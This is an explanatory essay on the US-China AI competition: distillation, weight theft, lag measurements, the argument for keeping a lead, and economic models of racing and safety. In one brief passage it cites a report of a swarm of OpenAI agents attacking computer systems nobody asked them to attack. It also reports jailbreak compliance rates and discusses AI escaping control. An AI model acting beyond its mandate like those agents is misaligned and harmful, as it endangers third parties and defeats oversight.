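Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and Meta recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in the summer of 2025. California, where most of the American developers have their main offices, does not enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor, but employees still may not take trade secrets. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain such secrets, which OpenAI denied.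 Hiring also takes time to narrow a lead, because new employees need chips and time to do their work. Meta released Muse Wonder more than a year after its recruiting drive.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. A company can do this openly with its own models. In its R1 paper of January 2025, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a smaller base model from Alibaba. The model scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems after training on R1's answers, but only 47% after large-scale reinforcement learning without them. DeepSeek added that going beyond the existing frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

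The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which American developers' terms of use forbid. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, a developer in Shanghai, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

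DeepSeek denied the earlier accusation when *Nature* published its R1 paper in September 2025. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but it conceded that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other companies' models. DeepSeek's response addresses the claim about R1 but not Anthropic's later accusation, which is based on account records that outsiders cannot inspect. The numbers for the three companies also differ so much that they should probably be considered separately. DeepSeek had used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models, more than five times the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to it.

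Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which depends on stopping distillation, chip smuggling and the use of foreign data centres. Given a lag of about five months in 2026, this implies that the three practices together save Chinese developers seven to 19 months. How much of that comes from distillation is unknown. Distillation alone cannot close the gap, because a follower has to wait until the leader makes its model available, then collect the model's answers and train on them. A leader can slow distillation by hiding a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with its first reasoning models, or by keeping the model internal.

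### Theft of models and methods

Theft is the only one of these routes that could erase an internal lead almost overnight. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the finished model, even if the developer has never released it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could distil models, steal weights or copy secret methods. He cites a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, to support his view that developers are not on track to protect themselves against a state.

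The best-known cases are more modest. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while setting up a company in China. A thief also needs a lot of compute to use a stolen model widely, and stolen weights become outdated as quickly as any others. Methods are easier to pass on, since a researcher can explain the main idea in a conversation, and they remain useful for the next model.

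### What the gaps since 2023 show

If a lead compounds, each of the follower's new models should appear longer after its American equivalent than the last one did, and one company should stay first through several rounds of releases. If the leader improved twice as fast as a follower that could not copy it, the backward lag (the time since the leader reached the follower's current level) would grow by six months a year.

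When the leader's advances spread to its rivals, the lag stays within a range or shrinks, and first place changes hands. The lag can stop growing even if the leader does faster research. Suppose the leader gains 28 points a year, while the follower gains 14 from its own research plus 2 from copying for each point it trails by. The gap widens until it reaches 7 points. Copying then adds 14 points a year, so both gain 28 points a year and the follower stays three months behind.

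The gap between the United States and China is consistent with advances spreading from leaders to followers. On Epoch's index, China's lag shrank from about 15 months in mid-2024 to between 4.4 and 7.8 months for the models that set records from January to August 2026. If the whole American frontier had sped up from October 2025 in the way METR measured at Anthropic, and China had not, the lag would have grown by about five months by August 2026. Instead, it was near the low end of its historical range.

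Anthropic's rise in 2026 is the best case for compounding among American companies. Between mid-May and 9 November, its best public model went from 5.8 points behind OpenAI's to 5 points ahead. But Anthropic was holding back a stronger model in May, and OpenAI caught up eight days after the November release.

These are all public models, and METR's data on unreleased ones cover only the past year, so an internal lead could be growing unseen. A growing lead would show up in 2027 if record-setting Chinese models repeatedly came out more than eight months behind, or if one American developer stayed first after each rival had released two new flagships. So far, the measured gaps are consistent with advances spreading from the leader to its rivals.

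## The argument that one country must lead

Many American officials and executives believe that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI. They seldom set out their reasoning in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Powerful AI gives a country a large military and economic advantage.
2. The leading country shapes how the world uses AI.
3. The rival state would use AI for worse purposes or build it less safely.
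4. A lead of months is enough to matter.
5. Slowing down would forfeit the lead.
6. One's own country must therefore stay ahead.

An official in Beijing could accept nearly all of this argument. Only the third premise distinguishes between the two countries, and each government can put the other's name in it. If both do so, both have a reason to race, although at most one of them can lead.

### Who makes the argument

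Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 gives the most detailed version of the argument, describing two possible worlds in 2028. In one, the United States has stopped chip smuggling and distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. American AI runs much of the world economy, and the United States uses its position to win China's cooperation on safety. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts AI to use in its economy and armed forces faster than the United States does. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, and Chinese hackers get into critical infrastructure almost everywhere.

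In 2026 the best Chinese models were already about five months behind, so the second world starts from roughly the present gap. Anthropic therefore does not fully accept the fourth premise. It treats a lead of a few months as nearly a tie and wants a much longer one. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding objects in the ChinAI newsletter article *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that there are more than two possibilities. For example, the United States could stay a few months ahead and also adopt AI faster than China.

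Dario Amodei proposed in October 2024 that a coalition of democracies should seek a clear lead in AI. In a newspaper article three months later, he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged the incoming Trump administration to secure a "historic advantage" for the free world (Amodei and Pottinger 2025). They expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most scientific fields by 2027. Ding complains that such dates are always about two years away. His complaint is only partly fair to the May paper, which describes the world in 2028, because AI of this kind could still arrive in 2027.

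OpenAI made a similar case to the government in its March 2025 submission on AI policy, which contrasted American AI built on democratic principles with authoritarian AI built under the Chinese Communist Party. According to Mahmood's congressional testimony (2026), OpenAI sent a memo to a House committee in February 2026, "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", which accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling American models.

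The Trump administration called its AI plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". When asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, the president said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). In June, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had called a Chinese lead the biggest risk of AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September, Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

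Members of Congress talk the same way. *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks both worried about China eroding the American lead. Both are Republicans, but Democrats are also concerned about China's use of technology. *The CCP's Escalating Assault on Democracy and Human Rights* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025) accuses Beijing of using new technologies to repress its citizens more effectively. That supports the third premise, although someone can accept that premise without wanting a race.

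### Opposite policies

People who agree that the United States must lead still disagree about whether to sell chips to China and whether to regulate American developers.

Anthropic takes the strictest position on selling chips to China. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The administration is in the middle, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang would sell more.

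Views on regulation are just as divided. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could end it. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes minimal regulation as part of the president's plan to keep the lead. But Amodei asks for binding rules modelled on aviation safety in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Outside experts would have to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three, and the government could block a model that failed.

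| | Chips for China | Rules for American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter limits | Mandatory outside tests, with power to block a release |
| Trump administration | Ban on the best chips, licences for the H200 | As few as possible |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | No Chinese access to American AI systems | Relief from state laws |
| Kyle Chan, Brookings | Selective limits | More oversight, and some safety rules shared with China |

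They disagree because they have different theories about what keeps a country ahead. If the lead depends on how fast American companies can build, every rule weakens it. If it depends on China's shortage of chips, the United States can keep its lead with strict rules at home, but not with large chip sales abroad. Most of them still support selling American AI to the rest of the world. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026), for instance, argues that innovation is not enough without wide adoption in allied countries.

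### The charge of self-interest

Critics accuse companies of citing competition with China to win contracts and avoid regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Palantir and Scale AI, which supply the American military, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, told Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won lucrative contracts. However, the defence secretary had already warned the technology industry about China's ambitions in 2019, so the companies did not invent the concern.

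The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used this argument to oppose regulation. In a 2023 essay, he called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI and said American companies should build as fast as they could. His firm invests in such companies. OpenAI also cited China when it asked for relief from state laws.

An opinion article in The Daily Wire makes the reverse accusation against Anthropic, claiming that the company exploits a real threat to justify rules that would secure its dominance. Large companies can afford outside tests more easily than small ones, but Amodei would apply the tests only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, which would exempt most startups.

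A company's position is somewhat better evidence of sincerity when it costs the company money. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they were based, which meant turning away paying customers. The policy also had a business advantage, since it made distillation harder. Whether the argument's premises are true does not depend on a company's motives.

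### How large the advantage would be

Amodei imagines a country with a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. Its government could assign 10 million of them to military strategy, 10 million to making drones, 10 million to weapons research and so on. He thinks that against a rival three years behind in AI, such a country could be like American marines of the Second World War facing medieval swordsmen.

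Three years is about five times the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI measured between American and Chinese models. Even if the comparison is right, it does not show how much advantage a seven-month lead gives.

Ding doubts that the advantage would arrive so quickly. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, meaning inventions such as electricity that eventually change most industries, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, adds that even with a better model, someone still has to obtain the minerals for drones, build the factories and train the soldiers.

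Anthropic expects AI to be different and writes that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding points out that Anthropic's source is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where development cycles have become very short. Countries at peace usually have less reason to hurry. One of Ding's readers objected that he was ignoring how fast AI might improve, especially if it improves itself. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This supports the reader's point about capability, but it is little evidence of how quickly an army can reorganise.

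Reorganisation can be slow even for AI companies. Ding describes an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad code from the AI, and they had to redesign their jobs around supervising the AI. A ministry or a car manufacturer would have far more to change.

The case for a rapid advantage is much stronger in cyber operations, which need no factories and few people. With early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A hostile state with the same model could have looked for similar bugs to exploit. Ding replies that many of Firefox's systems were fairly well protected and that defenders may gain as much as attackers. But whether defenders gain as much depends on who gets the model first. A few months of early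 access can be valuable in this field even if AI takes decades to change the rest of the economy.

### Whether the leader sets the rules

Anthropic believes the political system in which companies build the best AI will shape the rules for everyone else. It expects a continuing contest in which each side tries to spread its own standards, and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

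Ding compares this with the early hopes for the internet. American officials once expected it to spread democracy, but it did not liberate China, Russia or Iran. He cites two scholars of internet governance who think Chinese internet technology is equally unlikely to make other countries authoritarian. A government's politics affect how it uses a technology at least as much as the technology's origin does.

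Users also mix products from both countries. The American search company Perplexity offered its subscribers a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove censorship. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, according to testimony by Kyle Chan published by Brookings. Chinese models are less capable than American ones but have overtaken them in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

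Anthropic answers that capability is one of the main reasons people choose a model. Revenue supports this, since American developers earn far more than Chinese ones. But downloads are evidence against it, because many developers will accept a slightly weaker model if it is free and they can alter it. So a country can lose first place in capability and still greatly influence how people use AI.

A country could lead in AI and still misuse it. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing uses that would have included mass domestic surveillance. Amodei does not assume that democracies will behave well. He wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and he would admit countries to his proposed coalition only if they rejected AI-powered repression.

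### Whether China would do worse

There is strong evidence that the Chinese government uses AI for repression. In Xinjiang, a region in western China with a large Muslim population, security agencies have used facial recognition and collected biometric data on a huge scale. Anthropic fears that powerful AI would end such a state's need for human enforcers, one of the last limits on its power. Ding shares the concern about surveillance but thinks it is a big leap to conclude that China keeping pace in AI would lead to permanent repression around the world.

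The evidence on safety is more mixed. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CAISI found that when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

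These figures show that the Chinese models were easier to misuse and that their makers published less, but not which country is more likely to lose control of a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that Bauschard quotes, Amodei (2026) wrote that Chinese projects would run risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". But earlier in the essay, he described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He added that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

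Bauschard sees a deeper contradiction in Amodei's position, which is that he warns AI may escape human control but, when he writes about China, assumes it will obey whichever state owns it. If developers cannot control the most powerful systems, leading does not give a country the advantage Amodei expects, and hurrying increases the danger. Amodei could reply that a democracy with a lead would at least have time to solve the control problem, but this holds only if it uses that time for safety.

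Chinese officials describe the United States as the danger. In September 2026, after American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation, China's commerce ministry said Washington was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). A foreign ministry spokesman said fearmongering and "vicious competition" served nobody's interest. These statements, like Bessent's, show a government's position, but the two governments' records on surveillance and censorship are better evidence of how they would use AI.

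### Seven months ahead, but slow to adopt

Bauschard asks what a country leads in, by how much and for how long. One country may have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has AI in more factories, hospitals and phones. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China. They include races to invent and to bring AI into the economy, national security organisations and markets around the world.

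Suppose that one country's best models are seven months ahead of the other's, but its organisations are slower to adopt them. If each country starts using a model only after some delay, the lead in actual use is:

lead in use = lead in models + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

If the leader develops a model seven months before the follower but takes 18 months to put it to work, while the follower takes six, the follower is five months ahead in use (7 + 6 − 18 = −5), although it never had the better model. The leader stays ahead in use only if its adoption takes less than seven months longer than the follower's.

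The answer may differ from one field to another, as in this made-up example:

| Field | Leader's adoption time | Follower's adoption time | Who is ahead in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 1 month | 1 month | Leader, by 7 months |
| Office work | 12 months | 6 months | Leader, by 1 month |
| Factories | 24 months | 9 months | Follower, by 8 months |

The leader would have an advantage in a sudden cyberattack, but the follower would have an advantage in manufacturing. Which country "leads in AI" therefore depends on whether they are competing in a short crisis or over a decade of economic growth.

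The formula also shows that a lead in models matters less the more slowly AI spreads, which is why Anthropic and Ding disagree about the value of a few months. If organisations adopt AI within weeks, as Anthropic expects armed forces to do, neither country can fall seven months behind through slow adoption, so the country with the better model stays ahead. If adoption takes five years, a country with a seven-month lead in models loses it by adopting AI just 12% more slowly than its rival.

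Anthropic considers model capability the most important part of the competition, but admits that China could make up for having weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply abroad.

But it is far from certain that China adopts AI faster. Ding has written about its "diffusion deficit", a tendency to adopt technologies less widely than one would expect from its inventions. For example, the share of businesses that use cloud computing is half as large in China as in America. He also finds that China is less efficient at sharing technology between its civilian and military industries. On the other hand, by one estimate China already uses more tokens than the main Western suppliers process. Neither comparison shows which country adopts AI faster, because cloud computing is an older technology and tokens measure volume, not usefulness. If American organisations took 12 months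 to adopt a new model and Chinese ones took 18, a seven-month American lead in models would become a 13-month lead in use.

### What China is trying to do

Some analysts doubt that China is in the race that American officials describe. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person. They want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services. Chinese companies put much of their effort into making models cheaper to run and building robots. One company, Unitree, says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

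Chinese government documents support much of this. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy, which set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no date for AGI. But a government that wants wide adoption can also want the best models. The State Council's 2017 AI plan called AI a new focus of international competition and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

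The companies have different aims. In the same month of 2024, Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said that a foundation model without applications was worthless, and Liang Wenfeng told 36Kr that DeepSeek's goal was AGI and that China could not remain a follower forever. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Li was selling applications and Wu was raising expectations for a cloud business, so both had commercial reasons for what they said.

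According to Chan, Chinese developers focus on efficiency largely because they lack chips and capital. If he is right, their present priorities are a poor guide to what they would do with more compute. China's emphasis on adoption is therefore a reason to doubt that it will overtake the United States soon, but not a reason to doubt that it wants to.

### Whether slowing down would forfeit the lead

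Amodei wants to slow down without losing the lead. He argues that democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead of Chinese projects, but no more. A lead of seven months would allow seven months of delay in total, not seven months every year. Trump draws a stricter conclusion. He told reporters in September that some guardrails were possible, but he was reluctant to add any that might make the United States lose its leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

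Parrack objects that a lead counted in months understates the American position, because the United States would keep its larger supply of chips even if it slowed down at the frontier. He argues that slowing down might reduce the country's overall speed only slightly or not at all.

A slower leader also gives its followers less to copy. A follower that gains 14 points a year from its own research, plus 2 for every point by which it trails, stays 7 points behind a leader gaining 28 points a year. If the leader slows to 20 points a year, the gap settles at 3 points and the follower slows to 20 points a year as well. The leader would lose first place only if it gained fewer than the 14 points a year that the follower gains from its own research.

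An American slowdown is risky because nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from copying. If Chinese developers make most of their gains themselves, even a modest slowdown could let them pass American developers. Theft of an unreleased model could also let them pass.

### How China might respond to a growing American lead

Even if every premise is true, trying to stay far ahead could provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, warned that Beijing might act if it believed American companies were close to AGI. It could move against Taiwan, attack American interests elsewhere or sabotage the AI projects before the American advantage became permanent. A war over Taiwan would also threaten TSMC's factories, which the American lead in compute depends on.

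Anthropic expects the opposite. In its first scenario, an overwhelming American advantage deters aggression and gives Washington more influence over Beijing. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, Bessent made a similar claim in June, saying that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. He may be right, but the two governments agreed on talks and an incident alert system while Chinese models were only about five months behind, so a lead of 12 to 24 months was evidently not necessary. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a research and cultural organisation, asks what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington restricts China's access to compute.

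So far China has responded to American pressure with economic measures. In June 2026 it barred exporters from supplying goods with both civilian and military uses to ten American entities, including two rare-earth companies. It also excluded 46 American companies from government purchasing, in retaliation for the Pentagon labeling Chinese technology companies as military-linked. These steps are far less serious than an attack on Taiwan, but China took them when its models were only months behind and it could still hope to catch up.

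Deterrence works best once a country has a large lead, but its rival is most tempted to strike first while that lead is growing. If American models improved twice as fast as Chinese ones from now on, a lead of five months would take about 14 months to reach a year and more than three years to reach two. During that time Beijing could see the gap widening and would still have the means to act.

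## Models and experiments on racing and safety

Companies, like governments, can end up in a race that none of them wants. Economists and philosophers have modeled this problem mathematically, which requires them to specify what a company gains by going faster and who bears the harm if something goes wrong. They reach different conclusions, mostly because they start from different assumptions.

### A race among teams

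In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. A journal version appeared in 2016.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

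The best choice for one team depends on what the others choose. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, it wins more often but less safely:

gain from winning more often = ε × s × e ÷ μ

loss from winning less safely = ε ÷ n

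The team stops cutting safety when the two are equal, at s = μ ÷ (e × n), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same e and μ, it is 80%. If μ rises to 2, two teams choose complete safety, because capability matters more to who wins and cutting safety improves a team's chances less.

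Knowledge makes the race more dangerous. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level, s, equals its lead in capability divided by e, the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 takes 30% of full precautions. Amodei uses the same logic when he argues that democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead.

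More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others. When capability matters a great deal (μ = 10, again with e = 1), the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

The model has a single winner and a single round of choices. A team can't see a rival slow down and then slow down in response, so the model is better suited to explaining why a race might start than showing whether the racers could stop it.

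### Gan's model of a takeoff

An economist at Texas A&M University has made a detailed attempt to put numbers on such a race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three developers during a "takeoff", the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research always gets 5% of a developer's compute. The developer chooses the share x for capability research, and customers get the rest. Capability F rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, at this speed:

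speed of progress = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

K is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months. φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of capability F, and it grows tenfold during the takeoff because better models help with research. The exponent of 0.5, which is roughly what Parrack's estimate implies, represents diminishing returns to compute.

The danger at any moment is:

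hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, k(F) is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. One year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. If the developer slows down, it knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months there. The total hazard over the whole takeoff is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

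#### Why half the research takes only four months longer

At full speed, with x at 50%, the takeoff lasts 18 months. Cutting x to 25% lengthens it to only 22.1 months.

1. Half the research compute still gives 71% of the speed, since 0.5^0.5 = 0.71. If compute never grew, an 18-month takeoff would therefore take 25.5 months, not 36.
2. Compute does grow, and at an exponent of 0.5 this doubles research speed every 12 months for any given share. The research done by month T is proportional to 2^(T/12) − 1.
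3. At full speed, this comes to 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83. At 71% of the speed, the developer has to reach 1.83 ÷ 0.71 = 2.59.
4. Solving 2^(T/12) − 1 = 2.59 gives T = 12 × log₂(3.59) = 22.1 months.

A moderate cut in research therefore adds little time. Developers would have to cut the research share to 0.06%, about 1/800 of the racing level, to reach 69 months.

#### The prize and the hazard externality

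Each month of head start raises a developer's odds of beating a rival to a commercial prize by about 8%, and a full year multiplies them by 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

A catastrophe destroys the businesses of all three developers, whichever of them causes it, so each bears only part of the danger it adds. Gan calls this problem the hazard externality. Suppose each company is worth $100 billion, and one of them speeds up in a way that adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. The three together lose $3 billion in expected value, but the company that sped up loses only $1 billion. It will accept the risk for any gain above $1 billion, although the industry as a whole would need more than $3 billion. Neither figure includes losses to people outside the industry.

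Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the hazard, H, before a developer will accept it. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three developers, the reduction only has to make up for receiving profits later, so 0.0025 is enough. A developer deciding alone needs three times as much, 0.0075, because it counts only a third of the benefit. The risk of losing the prize adds another 0.075. A racing developer therefore refuses a month's delay unless it reduces H by at least about 0.083, which is 33 times the reduction needed under the common rule.

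| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

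The contest and the externality each increase the other's effect on risk. Removing the contest alone closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the externality is removed first, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about two thirds of the gap.

#### More developers, open publication and restraint

In Gan's model, each developer races harder when there are more developers, because it has more rivals to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller fraction of the total hazard. This result depends on the assumption that a new developer does not add to the industry's total hazard at a given research share, so each developer's part shrinks. If each developer's hazard stays fixed instead, the incentive to compete for the prize is strongest with three developers and weakens after that. Total risk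 still rises with the number of developers in the cases Gan calculated, which range from one developer to five.

In Gan's analysis, developers would slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to if they all published their findings immediately. They would all work from the same frontier, so nobody could get ahead and the contest would disappear. The externality would disappear too, because each developer's research would bring forward everyone's arrival and raise everyone's hazard in the same proportion. In practice, publication comes with a delay, and companies keep some findings back. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals. Chinese developers would read the same papers, and an American government that wants a long lead is unlikely to welcome that.

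If one developer alone cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. But if the prize is small compared with the rest of the business, rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

Extra safety work also reduces risk less when developers are racing. When Gan raised every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, the racers increased their capability research to 75% of compute, the most they could, and the risk was still 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk was 4%. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, will not slow the race.

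#### How far to trust the numbers

Gan assumed the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of companies, taking all three from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan also assumed the 50% research share, and chose the strength of the contest so that three racing developers would settle on exactly that share. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for developers to race this fast, but it can't show that competition makes them do so.

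The calculation that explains the race no longer works for short takeoffs, although the race gets worse. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes 50% a stable choice. The same danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so moving quickly through the dangerous levels reduces exposure more. With the contest at its original strength and a takeoff of nine or 12 months, developers put everything they can into research.

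The model also can't reproduce the assumed race if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10%, although they were not asked about a takeoff at full speed. At such low levels, impatience and the externality push developers beyond 50% even without the contest. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, a middle case, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average, and a common rule reduces the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

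The 69 months are also doubtful because compute in Gan's model keeps doubling every six months whatever the developers do, growing nearly 2,900-fold by the end. Investors would have to pay for this growth during almost six years in which the industry spent hardly anything on better AI models. The developers earn nothing from their customers during the takeoff, so Gan's model leaves out the link between better AI models and the money for chips.

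### Two firms that watch each other

Gan's developers choose a research share once and keep it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that observe each other and can change their development speed at any time, within a range from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or of public institutions, rises at a steady rate g between 0 and 1. A disaster can end both firms' profits, but only when at least one firm is above the threshold.

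A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Two cutoffs decide what happens:

both firms gain more from racing than from pacing if hazard < (1 − g) × (α − β)

racing is the best reply to a rival that always races if hazard < (1 − g) × α

Pacing here means advancing exactly with the threshold. The second cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up growth while its rival keeps growing.

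With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms race because the danger is too small to justify the profit they would lose by slowing down. Above 1, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even when its rival is reckless. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

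At a hazard of 0.9, for example, two firms that start level on the threshold would each earn 0.40 by pacing and 0.34 by racing. But a leader that slows down when its rival never does earns 1.5% less than if it had raced. The firms can therefore be stuck in a race even though both would earn more by pacing, or can pace indefinitely because each knows that if it cheated, the other would start racing again.

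Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to hold the firms back. Pacing is also easier when the firms are more patient.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms deploy their models only after a delay, a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams are safest when they know nothing. But in their race, which has one round of choices, a firm can use information only to decide how much to gamble, while firms that compete repeatedly can use it to catch a rival that breaks an understanding. Repeated competition is closer to the situation of developers that release a new model every few months, and these developers do hide their internal models.

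Unlike real developers, the two firms in the model also know exactly how dangerous each level of capability is and agree about it. If one developer believes the danger is above the cutoff and the other believes it is below, the threat of a renewed race won't keep them cooperating. Neither firm can reach the safety threshold sooner by spending more, so the model covers speed but not safety budgets.

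### Whether more competitors make it worse

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, in which each firm divides its share between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, each puts a larger part of its resources into speed, and the risk of disaster rises. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

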